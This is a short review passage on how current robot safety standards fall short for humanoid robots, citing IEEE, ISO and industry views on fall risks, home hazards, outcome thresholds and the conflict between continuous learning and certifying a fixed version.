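A study group of the engineering association IEEE argued in September 2025 that robot standards were not designed for humanoids. Prather and Keller (2025) point out in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that most standards assume a robot that is fixed or stays upright without active control. The average humanoid in their data weighs 66 kilograms and could trap a toddler or an elderly person if it fell. They also say that lifting someone out of bed is beyond the current standard for collaborative robots. They want the standards body ASTM to lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds.

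*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology. ISO 25785-1 has since reached the committee draft stage, which partly addresses the problem for factories but not for homes.

Novanta defends the drafters' cautious approach, which is to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, because AI-driven control is changing so fast. This is sensible, but each outcome needs a measurable threshold. Without one, a manufacturer and a regulator could disagree about whether the 96.4 percent success rate of Long and colleagues' stopping policy is a pass.

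Safety is harder to ensure in homes. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start working without cages within 18 months (by about April 2028) and thinks the standards are nowhere near ready. He quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who lists children, pets, clutter and changing light as dangers that a polished demonstration doesn't test. Cass wants manufacturers to show that their robots keep learning from every failure, as developers of self-driving cars do. He estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the data systems this requires.

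Continuous learning is hard to combine with approval that covers a fixed version of a product. In a factory, developers can let the policy learn and leave the safety functions unchanged, because scanners and fences work without identifying people or objects. A home robot works within reach of furniture, pets and people, and may need a learned detector to tell a toddler from a cushion. That detector would benefit most from learning after every failure, but every change to it requires a new assessment.
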